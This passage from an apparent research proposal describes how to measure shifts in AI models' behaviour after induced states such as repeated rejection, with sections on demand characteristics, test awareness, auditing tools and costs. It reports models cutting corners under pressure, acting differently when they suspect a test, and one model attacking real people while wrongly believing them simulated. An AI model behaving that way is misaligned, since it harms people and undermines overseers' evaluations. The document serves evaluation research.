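An induction can also suggest how the experimenter expects the model to behave. Psychologists call such hints *demand characteristics*. Usman's "pressure" message gave permission for a narrow shortcut, so a model that then took one was partly obeying the message. Williams raises a similar concern about *AI Wellbeing*, which asked models to say which of two experiences made them "more happy" or "less sad". The question assumes that a model can be happy or sad and may lead it to play the part of someone who can.

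To check whether the histories hint at the expected behavior, the evaluator can show them to people who don't know the study's purpose and ask what the model is supposed to do next. If they guess corner-cutting, the evaluator should rewrite that history. As another control, the evaluator can give the same information in a different tone, such as a calm report that seven answers were wrong. A model that cuts corners equally often after the calm report and the harsh rejections is probably responding to the information rather than the tone.

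### Models that recognise a test

Models often suspect they are being tested, and this may affect what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own review of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice or action in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour.

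If a model is equally likely to suspect a test after neutral and induced histories, that suspicion alone can't create a difference in behaviour between the two conditions. But it could hide one, since a model that suspects a test might leave a forbidden file alone in both. The induced history could also raise more suspicion than the neutral one, because seven rejections of a correct answer are unusual in real use and the model might notice.

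In each condition, the evaluator should measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested and try to reduce that suspicion, for example by basing the conversation histories on real conversations. Repeating some tests with stronger and weaker signs of artificiality would show how much the shift depends on those signs. Analysing only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test could bias the results, because the state may have influenced whether the model mentioned one.

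Harmful behaviour in an evaluation still counts as evidence about the model if it suspected a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to its evaluation task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

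### Existing tools

Petri, an automated auditing tool, can find states worth testing. An auditor model holds an open-ended conversation with the model under study, and a judge scores the transcript. Soligo and colleagues used it to check whether Gemma's training had worked beyond their fixed questions. The auditor tried to provoke negative emotions, for instance by dismissing or threatening the model, and the judge rated anger, fear, depression and frustration.

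This flexibility makes Petri better at discovering shifts than at measuring them. The auditor adapts to each reply, so every conversation is different and hard to match with a neutral one. An evaluator could use Petri to find a conversation after which a model behaves badly, save it, and write a matching neutral version for the controlled test.

PropensityBench already offers thousands of choices between a safe tool and a forbidden one, but its scenarios include failure and pressure. To isolate the effect of a state, an evaluator would have to run the same scenario after a neutral history and after one that induces the state, and add closed-form questions.

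The method of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could put shifts in different tasks on a common scale. It estimates the strength of a tendency from questions with known upper and lower limits, so an evaluator could estimate that strength once after neutral histories and once after induced ones. The questions would need limits close to the model's usual tendency, or even a large shift might not change any answers.

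Many evaluators can start from Inspect, AISI's software toolkit for running evaluations. In June 2026, AISI announced that it was also releasing parts of the research software used in its own tests.

### Cost and a smaller version

The full protocol has seven conditions: no history, a neutral history and the five states. With 3,400 closed-form questions in each, the model must give 23,800 answers. Testing for one rare form of corner-cutting takes 590 runs per condition, or 4,130 in total, before allowing for clustering or multiple outcomes.

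The agentic runs would probably cost more, although there are far fewer of them. If each closed-form answer uses 5,500 tokens, including 5,000 of history, the whole set uses about 130 million. At 50,000 tokens per agentic run, the corner-cutting test uses more than 200 million. Many providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, so reusing the same history costs less.

A developer that releases updates every few weeks could run a smaller version with only two conditions, seven rejections and the matching neutral history:

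- 860 paired benchmark questions, to check that accuracy stays within two points
- three choices that start near 50%, such as an ambiguous message, a free task choice and a piece of advice, with 100 scenarios for each
- 250 scenarios with a chance to cut corners

This comes to 2,820 answers and runs. After correction for testing four behavioural outcomes, the evaluation should detect a shift of 1 in log-odds in any of the three balanced choices. It is much less sensitive to rare behaviour. If corner-cutting starts at 2%, the rate would have to rise to about 9% for the evaluation to detect the change reliably. In later releases, the developer could replace rejection with praise, hostility or long neutral work.

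The full version is worth running when the smaller one finds a shift, when the model will work for long periods without supervision, or when training has changed its character. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend a similar check after any safety training that shapes a model's character, such as training it to avoid risks, because this training could also make the model more anxious or complacent.

Developers will also want to know whether a new version is more sensitive to failure than the last. This means comparing the two versions' shifts, and each shift is itself a difference between two uncertain rates. Detecting a difference between the shifts therefore takes about twice as many runs per condition as detecting a shift of the same size in one model, so developers should keep the old version's results and scenarios to reuse.
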